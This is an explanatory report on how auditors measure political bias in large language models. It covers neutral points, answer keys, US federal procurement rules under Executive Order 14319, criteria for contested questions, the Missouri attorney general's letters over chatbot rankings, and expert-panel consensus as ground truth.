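# Auditing AI Political Bias When Auditors Disagree About the Right Answers

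## What a political bias audit measures and where auditors disagree

A political bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system favors one political side. Most such audits test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The auditor may be a university group, a government buyer, a newspaper (the Washington Post ran a test in June 2026) or the company that built the model (OpenAI and Anthropic both evaluate their own products). The auditor states a standard and reports how the system compares with it.

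People care about audit results because chatbots may influence politics. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which talking with a politically biased model shifted users' opinions and decisions. Most of the research and nearly all of the regulation discussed here come from the United States, so "left" and "right" usually have their American meanings.

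### The four steps of an audit

An auditor chooses the items (the test questions or prompts), collects the system's outputs, scores them, and compares the scores with a neutral point. The neutral point is the position or behavior that counts as zero slant.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines the neutral response as the one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. Stray, Yang and colleagues picked 20 issues that divide the American public and found ten real Reddit posts on each, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They collected eight AI responses to each of the 200 resulting prompts and scored them by the approval ratings of 7,434 Americans who had first stated their own position on the issue.

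Other audits score responses against a ground truth, which is the answer or label that the auditor treats as correct. The full set of ground truths is the answer key. This method works well for questions like the date of an election, but badly for contested questions, on which informed auditors disagree about what a correct or fair answer is. Political audits include many contested questions.

Much of the judgment in an audit goes into choosing the neutral point. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a grader places each response on a five-point scale between a left-wing sample text and a right-wing one, with 3 labeled "balanced". A more extreme right-wing sample would move the midpoint right, so the same response could earn a different score. Fisher and colleagues argue that no position on the political spectrum is neutral, since the moderate views between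 left and right are a political position too. Declining to take a position isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Many earlier studies gave models political questionnaires or opinion polls and measured the distance from the test's zero or from the spread of public opinion. Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has argued that either of those is neutral.

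Sometimes auditors have to write the standard themselves. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes, using LLM judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other systems. Grokipedia supplies no definition of neutrality, so the auditors based theirs on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. To check whether this tilted the result toward Wikipedia, they deleted the definition and scored 100 pairs of articles again. The labels matched exactly in 86.25% of cases and kept their direction in 93.8%, so the exact wording mattered little. Wikipedia's concept of neutrality may still have influenced the scores, because a language model without a definition can apply the notion of neutrality it absorbed in training, and Wikipedia is a likely source of that notion.

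An auditor prior is what an auditor believed or preferred about the issue or the system before the audit began. It can affect any of the four steps, even if the auditor is honest. For example, an auditor who thinks immigration is the most important current issue will write more items about it.

This report distinguishes slant from political bias, although people use the terms interchangeably in everyday speech. Slant is a systematic tilt of outputs toward one party or ideology, whether or not it is justified. Political bias is slant that neither the evidence nor the user's request justifies. If a user asks for a speech in favor of gun control, a one-sided speech is slanted but not biased, because the request justifies the slant.

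### Four disagreements that look like one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should adopt a carbon tax, and two auditors disagree about whether the reply is fair. Their disagreement could be about at least four things.

Auditors may disagree about the facts. For example, when a model's reply states that the climate is warming because of human activity, one auditor may score the statement as slanted and another as correct. Evidence can settle this kind of dispute, at least in principle.

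Auditors may also accept the same climate science but disagree about which values should decide a policy, such as how much to charge drivers today for the sake of people not yet born. Stray and colleagues similarly treat "is climate change occurring?" as a factual question and "do you favor carbon taxes?" as a question of values, and they deliberately kept to issues of values.

The dispute may also concern emphasis. Every sentence in the reply could be true even if four paragraphs discuss flooding and only half a sentence discusses heating bills. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models describe international conflicts, divides this kind of imbalance into four parts that a judge can look for: loaded wording (such as "collateral damage" where another text has "civilian casualties"), how grave an act sounds ("incident" or "massacre"), the strength and number of arguments for each side, and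 whether the same legal and ethical standards apply to both. One of its examples of unequal treatment is five detailed legal arguments for one party and two brief ones for the other. A judge can easily count the arguments, but deciding whether the difference is wrong is harder, since one party may simply have the better legal case.

Finally, auditors may disagree about which answers count as left or right. Americans usually code a carbon tax as left-wing, yet some conservative economists have long preferred it to regulation. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) lists free speech among the values that conservatives favor, though many civil-liberties lawyers on the left value it too. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had an older language model, GPT-3.5,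 write 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. They warn that their definitions of politics are Western and especially American. A mislabeled item can make a rightward slant appear leftward in the results, even if the auditor does everything else correctly.

People confuse the four disputes because all of them tend to produce the same complaint, "the model is biased". They need largely different remedies, since better evidence will not settle a disagreement about values, and giving each side the same number of words will not correct a false statement.

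### Why slant does not prove bias

If an audit has ten factual items and Party A likes the correct answer to seven of them, a model that gets everything right agrees with Party A seven times and with Party B three times. If the auditor has set the neutral point at five and five, this model shows a slant toward Party A, and a model can only reach the neutral point by getting at least two answers wrong.

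Real parties need not be right equally often, and the choice of items determines how much this affects an audit. An auditor can produce a seven-to-three split in favor of either party by choosing the topics.

Fulay and colleagues found what at first looks like this effect in practice. They studied reward models, which score candidate outputs during a chatbot's training. They trained small reward models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements about everyday facts, science and similar subjects, after removing the little political content they could find. They then used the models to score the matched political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements received higher average scores.

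The breakdown by topic does not fit very well with the idea that truth leans left. If scientific fact were driving the tilt, climate change should stand out, but the truth-trained models' additional tilt on climate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest additional leftward tilt was on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On taxation and the death penalty, the models scored the *right-leaning* statements higher. Fulay and colleagues tested whether superficial features of the wording explained the result. Wording seemed a likely cause for one of the four collections but not for the others, and they left the origin of the tilt open. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that training on apparently apolitical facts can produce slant, but it does not show whether the evidence justifies that slant.

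Hagendorff goes much further, arguing that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because honesty means following expert consensus on topics like climate and vaccines, and because avoiding harm and promoting fairness are central to progressive morality. On this view, correcting this leaning would make models worse, and "bias" is the wrong word for it.

This argument is stronger on honesty than on harm. The honesty half holds for factual questions where the consensus is clear and one party rejects it, and an auditor should not penalize correct answers to those questions. It does not settle whether to adopt a carbon tax. The harm half rests on a choice of values, as Hagendorff partly concedes when he notes that a conservative framework would give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that AI developers leave these out. Someone who holds those values will read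 his explanation of how the lean arises as a description of bias. He also grants that many of the studies reporting a leftward lean have poor methods, but then relies on how many of them agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when studies share a flaw, such as forcing models to answer multiple-choice questionnaires.

Zero slant does not prove that a model is free of bias. Fisher and colleagues point out that giving opposing perspectives equal treatment can mislead users about how credible each one is, and that pursuing neutrality may bring lower-quality information into the model's answers.

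### The US government's two requirements

Since 2025 these distinctions have affected federal contracts. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23 of that year. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), US agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking.* The model answers factual prompts truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
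- *Ideological neutrality.* The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers do not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order's three examples of failure all involve race or gender, and these complaints come mainly from the American right. In one example, an image generator changed the race or sex of Vikings and popes.

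On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo's tone is drier than the order's. OMB left out "such as DEI" when it restated the second principle, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

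For every LLM purchase, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of matters such as training, known risks and benchmark scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

None of the four has to include a test for political slant. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the developer's system prompt, details of the model's content filters, the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, or benchmark scores that compare ambiguous with straightforward questions.

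In its memo, OMB requires no specific test and provides no answer key or passing score. It mentions "prompt pairs" only once, as an example in parentheses. In that method, a tester sends two prompts that differ in political direction and compares the replies. OMB left testing this open because the president's order told it to avoid over-prescription and to let vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents. The penalties are more definite. Agencies are to treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, and a vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance pays the cost of removing its system. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

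Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors end up evaluating themselves, although an earlier OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation. Her own organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belongs to a coalition that told OMB that Grok fails the standard, citing among other things outputs that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Agencies kept using Grok. Hickok's complaint is about enforcement, but measurement is also a problem, because M-26-04 contains no agreed test that the coalition could have used to prove its claim or that xAI could have used to rebut it.

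Agencies have since filled in the details differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, has the strictest wording. The executive order's duty on developers concerns what they *intentionally* encode, while the department's contract clause requires that the system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause sets a standard for outputs, so a developer could fail it without intending any bias.

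The clause also requires documented bias evaluations, with prompt-pair and ambiguity tests "where feasible", and a new check every year. Vendors must correct, at their own expense, any material bias that the government identifies, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause describes the test suites as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it is unclear who chooses the test items. The letter does not cover management and operating contracts, the type under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

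The Pentagon followed with a memo on October 20, 2026. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the memo makes compliance mandatory and provides three templates: for choosing which disclosures to require, for solicitations and for contracts. Each part of the department may adapt the language to the context and risk of a purchase, so two offices could hold the same model to different standards.

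The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has moved the other way. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, objected to the GSA's draft clause. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other advocacy groups called the draft's "unbiased AI principles" ill-defined. The final clause took effect on October 19. It mostly drops that term and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did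 not know exactly what that phrase means and that it could mean very different things to different people.

### Where truth-seeking and neutrality collide

The two principles are compatible as long as everyone agrees on the facts. A defender of the order can say that neutrality forbids only *manipulating* responses, and that giving a true answer is not manipulation. This is clearly right for the boiling point of water. But when people dispute the facts, an auditor must decide which answer is true before judging whether a response is manipulated.

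A model that says without qualification that human activity is warming the climate passes a test of truth-seeking, but an auditor could argue that it disfavors a viewpoint by default under the Energy Department's wording. If the developer adds a paragraph of doubt to satisfy that auditor, another will object that the evidence does not support the uncertainty the model now reports. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty cannot settle the dispute, because the two auditors disagree about whether reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory."

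The order's description of DEI creates a harder case because it includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers use experiments to study whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race, and an accurate summary of their work may need one of those concepts. Auditors will disagree about whether such a summary is truth-seeking or dogma. To score it, someone has to decide how much of the question the evidence can answer, and OMB has not told agencies who should make that decision.

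## Deciding which questions have a correct answer

An audit team has to decide whether each question has a correct answer before it can score any responses. A team that scores a contested question for accuracy presents its own opinion as the truth, and one that treats a settled question as contested may penalize a model for stating a fact plainly.

Teachers have much the same problem as auditors. Since the 1970s, philosophers of education have argued about which questions a teacher should present as settled and which as open, and their answers apply fairly well to audits.

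### Rival criteria for a contested question

The simplest rule is the behavioral criterion, under which a question is contested if people disagree about it. An auditor can apply it with an opinion poll, for instance by requiring that at least 30 percent of the public support each side, without judging who is right. But people also disagree about things that are not in doubt. John Petrovic, introducing a special issue of Thresholds in Education (2016), notes that the Holocaust becomes controversial under this rule because a small number of people deny it. A 30 percent threshold would prevent that, but it would still treat a settled question as contested if enough people believed a falsehood about it. A party could then stop auditors from scoring an inconvenient fact by persuading its own voters to reject it.

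The philosopher Robert Dearden proposed a stricter rule in 1981. Under his epistemic criterion, a question is contested only if people can take opposing sides on it and neither side's view is "contrary to reason." Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known defender, argues that schools exist to make students rational, so teachers should encourage them to accept a claim if and only if the evidence for it is adequate (summarized in *Criteria for Controversy*, Anders and Shudak, 2016). In practice, according to *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017), this means teaching known truths as true, correcting known falsehoods, and leaving the rest open. An auditor can copy this almost directly by giving credit for known truths, deducting for known falsehoods, and giving everything else no accuracy score.

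But someone has to decide which views are contrary to reason. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue*, Hand applied the criterion and concluded that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible and that teachers should therefore not present the question as open. When he wrote this in 2007, about half of Americans told pollsters that homosexual relations were morally wrong. Many of them would have said that Hand had built his own moral view into the criterion. According to Petrovic, Hand dismisses such objections as relativism. Petrovic replies that Hand must then explain where the standards of reason come from and why everyone should accept them. Brett Bertucio, writing in the same issue of Thresholds in Education, thinks that people no longer share enough moral philosophy for the criterion to work, and that power ends up determining which views count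 as reasonable. Hand maintains his position in *Revisited* (2025), where he surveys the objections to his original article and argues that one of the main ones fails.

The objection is much stronger for moral questions than for factual ones, where people of different politics share more of the standards of evidence. For facts, Tillson suggests requiring a consensus of experts, because teachers mostly pass on knowledge that other people established. Auditors also rely mostly on knowledge established by others. Requiring consensus can delay the recognition of true claims. Tillson observes that Darwin's views on evolution may have counted as knowledge while experts were still divided over them. An auditor can probably accept leaving a few true claims unscored for some years. Tillson also limits his defense of the criterion to "momentous" propositions, those on which a false belief does real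 damage, such as whether smoking causes cancer. An audit team with limited time could use the same test to decide which factual items to check most carefully.

The political criterion covers only moral questions and counts one as open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as human rights and tolerance, do not settle it. By this test, racial supremacy is a closed question and the ethics of eating meat is an open one. Hand objects that public values determine what a state may enforce, not what a teacher may recommend. Anders and Shudak add that public values change, as they did on divorce. Americans once widely regarded divorce as a threat to the family and so to the state, then argued about it, and now mostly treat it as a private choice. Under the political criterion, the question was first closed, then open, then closed again with the opposite answer.

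Journalists draw similar lines, usually without stating a rule. The media scholar Daniel Hallin described three spheres in *The "Uncensored War"*, his 1986 book on press coverage of Vietnam. In the sphere of consensus, reporters assume that everyone agrees and see no need for an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers roughly what the two major parties argue about, they try to be balanced. They ignore or condemn views in the sphere of deviance. An auditor who turns this description of journalists' behavior into a rule will overlook the same views the press overlooks. For the first years of the war, American reporters placed serious opposition to it outside the range of respectable opinion, and when they later began to take the critics seriously, the critics' arguments had not changed.

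### Climate change, abortion and the 2020 election

The four approaches give quite different results for three familiar American disputes.

| Approach | Do humans cause global warming? | Should abortion be legal? | Did Biden win in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral criterion | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Epistemic criterion | Settled: yes | Contested | Settled: yes |
| Political criterion | No verdict, since the question is factual | Depends on which public value comes first | No verdict, since the question is factual |
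| Hallin's spheres | Contested in much 1990s coverage, settled in most newsrooms now | Legitimate controversy | Depends on the news outlet |

Much like Stray and colleagues, Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026), in *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy*, treat the cause of warming as settled and the response to it as open. They suggest that the political criterion could rule out responses that shift environmental burdens onto formerly colonized regions, because these conflict with equality. Many conservatives would reject that limit on the debate. An auditor who adopted it would take a side on climate policy while believing he was only classifying questions.

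On abortion, Anders and Shudak say that the epistemic criterion makes the issue controversial even though the US Constitution protected abortion when they wrote. Six years later, the Supreme Court ended that protection in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. An auditor who had treated the constitutional right as settling the moral question would have had to reclassify the item, though the moral arguments had not changed. The political criterion doesn't help much, since both sides appeal to public values, one to a woman's liberty and the other to a right to life. Some narrower questions about abortion do have answers, such as the medical question of whether it raises the risk of breast cancer. The major medical bodies that have reviewed the evidence say that it does not.

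The 2020 election is the hardest of the three for an audit team to handle, though the evidence is the clearest. Courts rejected nearly all of the roughly 60 lawsuits brought by Donald Trump and his allies, and recounts in disputed states confirmed that Joe Biden had won. Yet in repeated polls, most Republicans said his victory was not legitimate. Part of the difficulty is wording. "Who won?" has a correct answer, but "Was the election fair?" also covers complaints about late changes to mail-voting rules and how social media companies treated news stories, and some people who accept the count still answer no.

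The epistemic criterion is the best of the four for scoring accuracy because it is the only one that depends on evidence. It works badly on questions of value, so an audit team should not score those for accuracy, even when one member is sure that reason favors one side. The behavioral criterion is still useful as a warning. If much of the public rejects an answer that the auditors consider settled, the auditors should expect a challenge and publish their evidence for that item.

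### "Are tariffs good for America?"

Many items can't be classified, as worded, as having or lacking a correct answer, because they mix several kinds of question. In a typical example, "Are tariffs good for America?", the answer depends on what tariffs do, who ought to bear the cost, and what "good for America" includes.

The factual parts concern a policy's effects. In early 2018 the US government put tariffs on imported washing machines. The economists Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot later estimated that washer prices rose by about 12 percent. Dryer prices rose by about as much, although the tariff did not cover dryers, because stores tend to sell the two as a pair. Manufacturers added about 1,800 American jobs. Consumers paid roughly $1.5 billion a year more, or about $815,000 for each job. An auditor can check a model's claims about this case against these estimates, and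 can use surveys of economists to help check broader claims.

The choice of factual questions can still bias an audit. An auditor who asks only about jobs in protected industries will get an answer that favors tariffs. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, both then economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the 2018 tariffs were associated with a net loss of jobs across American manufacturing, because costlier materials and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. A fair audit needs to ask about jobs both in protected industries and in manufacturing as a whole. It should also mark some factual questions as unresolved, such as whether a tariff will make an industry competitive 20 years from now. A good response to those questions reports the uncertainty, and an auditor can score whether it does so without deciding which side is right.

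Auditors who agree on every number can still disagree about whether $815,000 is too much for a factory job. That is a question of values, which further study of washing machines can't settle. The cost is spread across millions of households that buy appliances, while the benefit goes to a few towns where a plant may hold the local economy together. Someone who cares most about household budgets will say the price is absurd, but someone who cares most about those towns, or about being able to manufacture goods domestically during a war, may pay it willingly.

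The classification part is which party the answer suits, and this has changed more than once. Republicans were the high-tariff party from Lincoln's time into the 1930s, while Democrats generally wanted lower duties. In 1993, more House Republicans than House Democrats voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement, and labor unions were among its fiercest opponents. Trump then made tariffs a Republican cause, although Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and raised some. The same criticism of tariffs would therefore have sounded Republican in 1995 and Democratic in 2025. An auditor should date every left or right label and record its basis, such as a party platform or a poll.

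Suppose a model replies that tariffs are bad for America because they raise prices. The auditor can score the claim about prices for accuracy, but not the judgment that tariffs are bad, though that judgment may count as evidence of slant in a different kind of test.

### Sorting items without outvoting anyone

Auditors will not all split and sort questions in the same way. Enzmann and colleagues brought together 23 teacher educators in Germany, in five small groups, to discuss which perspectives on climate policy belong in a classroom. The participants combined several criteria and shifted between them depending on the context. That may be sensible in a classroom, but in an audit it would let a team apply a strict standard to claims it dislikes and a loose one to the rest.

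A team can limit this by sorting in a fixed order:

1. The auditors agree in writing on one criterion, and split each compound question into parts.
2. Each auditor labels every part alone, as a settled fact, an unresolved fact, a question of value or a question of classification. For a settled fact, the auditor also writes down the answer and the evidence.
3. The team records how often the labels and the answers match, and reports agreement between left-leaning and right-leaning auditors separately from agreement within each group.
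4. The auditors discuss the mismatches once, since some will be misreadings. Parts on which they still differ go into a separate "disputed" class, with each side's reason attached.

A majority vote would be quicker, but it would let whichever side had more auditors decide the correct answers. A team of four liberals and two conservatives could settle every disputed item the liberal way and report results that showed no sign of the disagreement.

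Suppose a liberal and a conservative auditor sort 100 parts into those with a settled answer and those without. Both call 60 settled and agree on the answers, and both call another 20 unsettled. The liberal alone calls 10 more settled, and the conservative alone calls the last 10 settled. They agree on 80 percent of the labels, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. Each auditor calls 70 percent of the parts settled, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The team should publish this middling figure.

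Suppose a model gets 54 of the 60 agreed parts right, or 90 percent. It also matches the liberal's answer on 9 of the liberal's 10 extra parts, and the conservative's answer on 3 of the conservative's 10. The model then scores 63 out of 70 on the liberal's full key, still 90 percent, and 57 out of 70 on the conservative's, or 81 percent. Readers who see all three figures can tell how much of the result depends on the dispute, which they couldn't do with the single figure a majority vote would produce.

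The procedure lets one stubborn auditor keep any fact out of the main score. If a member of the team insists that Trump won in 2020, the item moves to the disputed class, and a model that repeats the false claim loses no points in the main score. Requiring written evidence makes this harder to do, and publishing the reasons lets outsiders see how weak an objection is. The label "disputed" also has to mean only that these auditors disagreed. A team that lets readers think it means the evidence is evenly balanced has gone back to the behavioral criterion. Agreement can mislead too, since auditors from both parties may share a mistaken assumption.

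### The Missouri letters

In the summer of 2025, a state government treated a question as factual before anyone had determined whether it had a correct answer. On June 23, researchers at MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology companies, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

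On July 9, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office called the prompt "a straightforward historical question." In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that results "appear to disregard objective historical facts" and asked for all documents on the training data, weighting or design that had led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavorably. He relied on a state law against false advertising and deception. Treating the ranking as fact helped his case, because it is easier to accuse a company of deceiving consumers with a false statement than with an opinion.

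An auditor can split the ranking in the same way as the tariff question. Bailey listed facts in Trump's favor: he moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the question to ChatGPT and reported the reply in *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. The reply included facts against him: his dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. An auditor can check every item on both lists, but the order of the presidents depends on how much each item weighs and on whether support for Israel counts as a record on antisemitism at all.

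Some of MRC's complaints concern things an auditor could fairly score, such as whether a response supports its own conclusion or leaves out part of a quotation. Meta AI's answer ranked Biden first but included a statement that its search results had no direct information on his stance. Gemini cited Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" of the 2017 Charlottesville protest, and MRC objected that Trump had also said that neo-Nazis "should be condemned totally." MRC's use of incident counts is weaker. It pointed out that the Anti-Defamation League counted 2,026 antisemitic incidents in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024, but a rise during Biden's presidency does not show that Biden caused it.

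The letter to Microsoft also contained a checkable error. Bailey cited MRC's article to say that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, but in that article Copilot was the one that refused to give a ranking.

Critics attacked both the premise and the threat. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, argued that "best president" has no objective answer on any matter, because the answer varies with a person's values. That is slightly too strong, since a president who came out ahead on every measure anyone cared about would rank first however the measures were weighted, but no president does so here. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that an attorney general may not use the threat of a consumer-protection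 case to change how a company's product ranks a president. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake."

The companies said very little in public. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* still lists only the letters.

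## Using expert consensus as the answer key

After an audit team separates factual items from questions of value, it needs correct answers for the factual ones. Auditors who write those answers themselves put their own beliefs into the answer key, however careful they are. They can reduce that risk by taking the answers from experts on the subject. But experts have political views too, and the auditors still decide which experts to ask and how much agreement is enough.

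### Building a key from a panel of economists

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's business school, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has polled a panel of prominent American economists since 2011. Members respond to each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The center publishes the votes by name, and pages such as *Chad Syverson* list one economist's votes and confidence beside the panel's medians.

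In September 2024, on the day Donald Trump and Kamala Harris debated, the center published the panel's votes on the statement "There is little empirical evidence that price gouging is causing high grocery prices." Harris had promised a law against price gouging on groceries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that 77 percent of the 44 economists agreed and none disagreed. Another 14 percent had no opinion or did not answer, which leaves about 9 percent who were uncertain.

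Whether this statement belongs in an answer key depends on rules that the audit team should write down before it looks at any votes.

The team first has to define its expert population. The panel's members come mostly from a few elite departments, and a wider group can give a different picture. The Bet On It blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* cites a survey in which only 49.3 percent of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and in which Democratic and Republican voters were often far apart on policy. The right population also varies by item. Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* includes a 2026 poll on whether economic insecurity did more than concerns about culture and identity to cause the recent rise of populism. Political scientists and sociologists also study that question, so a key that used only economists' votes would be hard to defend.

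The team should specify whose answers count toward the threshold as well as the threshold itself. If it requires 80 percent agreement, the grocery statement fails when the team counts all 44 members, because only 77 percent agreed. It passes when the team drops the members who gave no opinion, because agreement among the remaining 86 percent of the panel is about 90 percent. In the same poll, 88 percent agreed that widespread price controls cause substantial distortions, and Cato raised that figure to 99 percent by dropping non-answers and weighting votes by confidence. A sensible rule might require 80 percent agreement among those who gave an answer, no more than 5 percent opposed, and answers from at least 80 percent of the panel. The grocery statement passes all three tests, but the team should still check whether its findings change without it.

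Cato suspects that some members kept quiet to avoid criticizing Harris so close to an election. That is possible, but comments on the Clark Center page for the poll suggest that some of the hesitation was about the term itself. Judith Chevalier of Yale doubted that "price gouging" has a real meaning for economists, and Chad Syverson of Chicago answered "uncertain" because he did not know its precise definition. Fiona Scott Morton of Yale added that a lack of evidence does not show that the behavior never happened, since it is hard to study. The vote therefore supports the claim that there is little evidence of price gouging as a cause, but it does not support a model's flat denial that any grocer gouged its customers.

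Wording matters in the same way for the size of an effect. Since September 2022 the center has used only two words to describe it. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behavior in question, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear but experts might differ on whether the effect is substantial. An audit team can give these definitions to whoever scores the outputs.

Recording experts' confidence helps separate a firm consensus from a tentative one, but confidence is a poor basis for weighting votes. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analyzed the panel's early polls and found that members were more than a point more confident on questions with a large academic literature, as an auditor would hope. But members with doctorates from Chicago were about 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, after adjusting for expertise and other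 characteristics. Weighting by confidence would therefore give Chicago graduates more influence, on average, than Berkeley graduates with similar expertise. The unweighted share is the better main figure, with average confidence reported beside it.

An answer key also needs a date and a process for corrections. In the same September 2024 poll, Kenneth Judd of Stanford voted "strongly disagree" on a statement about presidential control of monetary policy when he meant the opposite, and the center added a note. An audit team should number each version of its key, set a date for reviewing every item, and rescore old outputs when an answer changes. Otherwise a model may lose points for answers that reflect research published after the vote.

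Even a key with no errors can mislead if the auditor uses only part of it. In the September poll, 95 percent of the panel also agreed that consumers bear a substantial portion of tariffs through higher prices, which contradicted Trump. Cato complained that the debate's moderators cited economists against Trump on tariffs but not against Harris on price controls. An auditor who picks items from expert polls can make the same kind of one-sided selection without noticing. The simplest protection is to include every poll statement that meets the threshold.

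### How much experts' politics affects their answers

Conservatives who distrust universities could object that an expert consensus may be a consensus of people with similar politics. Economics is a good place to test this objection because researchers have studied it there several times, once with a large experiment.

Gordon and Dahl looked at the panel's answers to 80 questions up to October 2012, when it had 41 members. Only 6 percent of answers went against the consensus, but their definition of consensus was generous because an "uncertain" answer did not count against it. For example, they counted a consensus on whether new Federal Reserve policies would raise growth by at least 1 percent in 2012, although 41 percent of the panel were uncertain and 54 percent disagreed. Under a stricter definition, 30 percent of answers differed from the most common one. Questions with a large academic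 literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus than questions with none.

They then looked for political camps among the members. For questions where views about markets or redistribution might influence the answers, they labeled one answer as the free-market one and tested whether some members chose it more consistently than others. The differences were no larger than chance would produce.

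Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus and Alignment*, reached a different conclusion from the same panel, finding that members' answers did line up along an ideological dimension. For *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) inferred the politics of 2,471 economists from campaign donations or signed petitions, then trained a program to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' academic papers. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist whose politics it had not seen, the best version could tell which was which about 72 percent of the time. Its predictions also correlated with panel members' answers to the questions Gordon and Dahl had labeled.

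The results can be reconciled. Gordon and Dahl tested for any differences among a few dozen people, and such a test can miss a modest trend that would show up with information about each person's politics. Strong consensus can also coexist with political division. If nine out of ten experts agree on every question but the tenth is nearly always a conservative, politics still predicts who dissents. Using representative surveys, Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, found that economists' policy beliefs were ideologically aligned despite moderately high agreement.

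Jelveh and colleagues' most worrying result for an auditor is that economists' published estimates correlate with their politics. They compared estimates of how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates, a number that helps determine the best top rate. Moving from the estimate with the most left-wing authors to the one with the most right-wing authors lowers the implied optimal rate from 77 to 60 percent. The causation may run in either direction, since an economist who keeps finding that taxes do great harm has a reason to move right. Either way, an auditor who takes a number from a single paper may end up with an answer key that reflects its authors' politics. The direction of an effect is usually safer to score than its size. For example, Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* describes experts who tend to agree that protectionism hurts growth and raises prices, though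 the size of these effects is often unclear.

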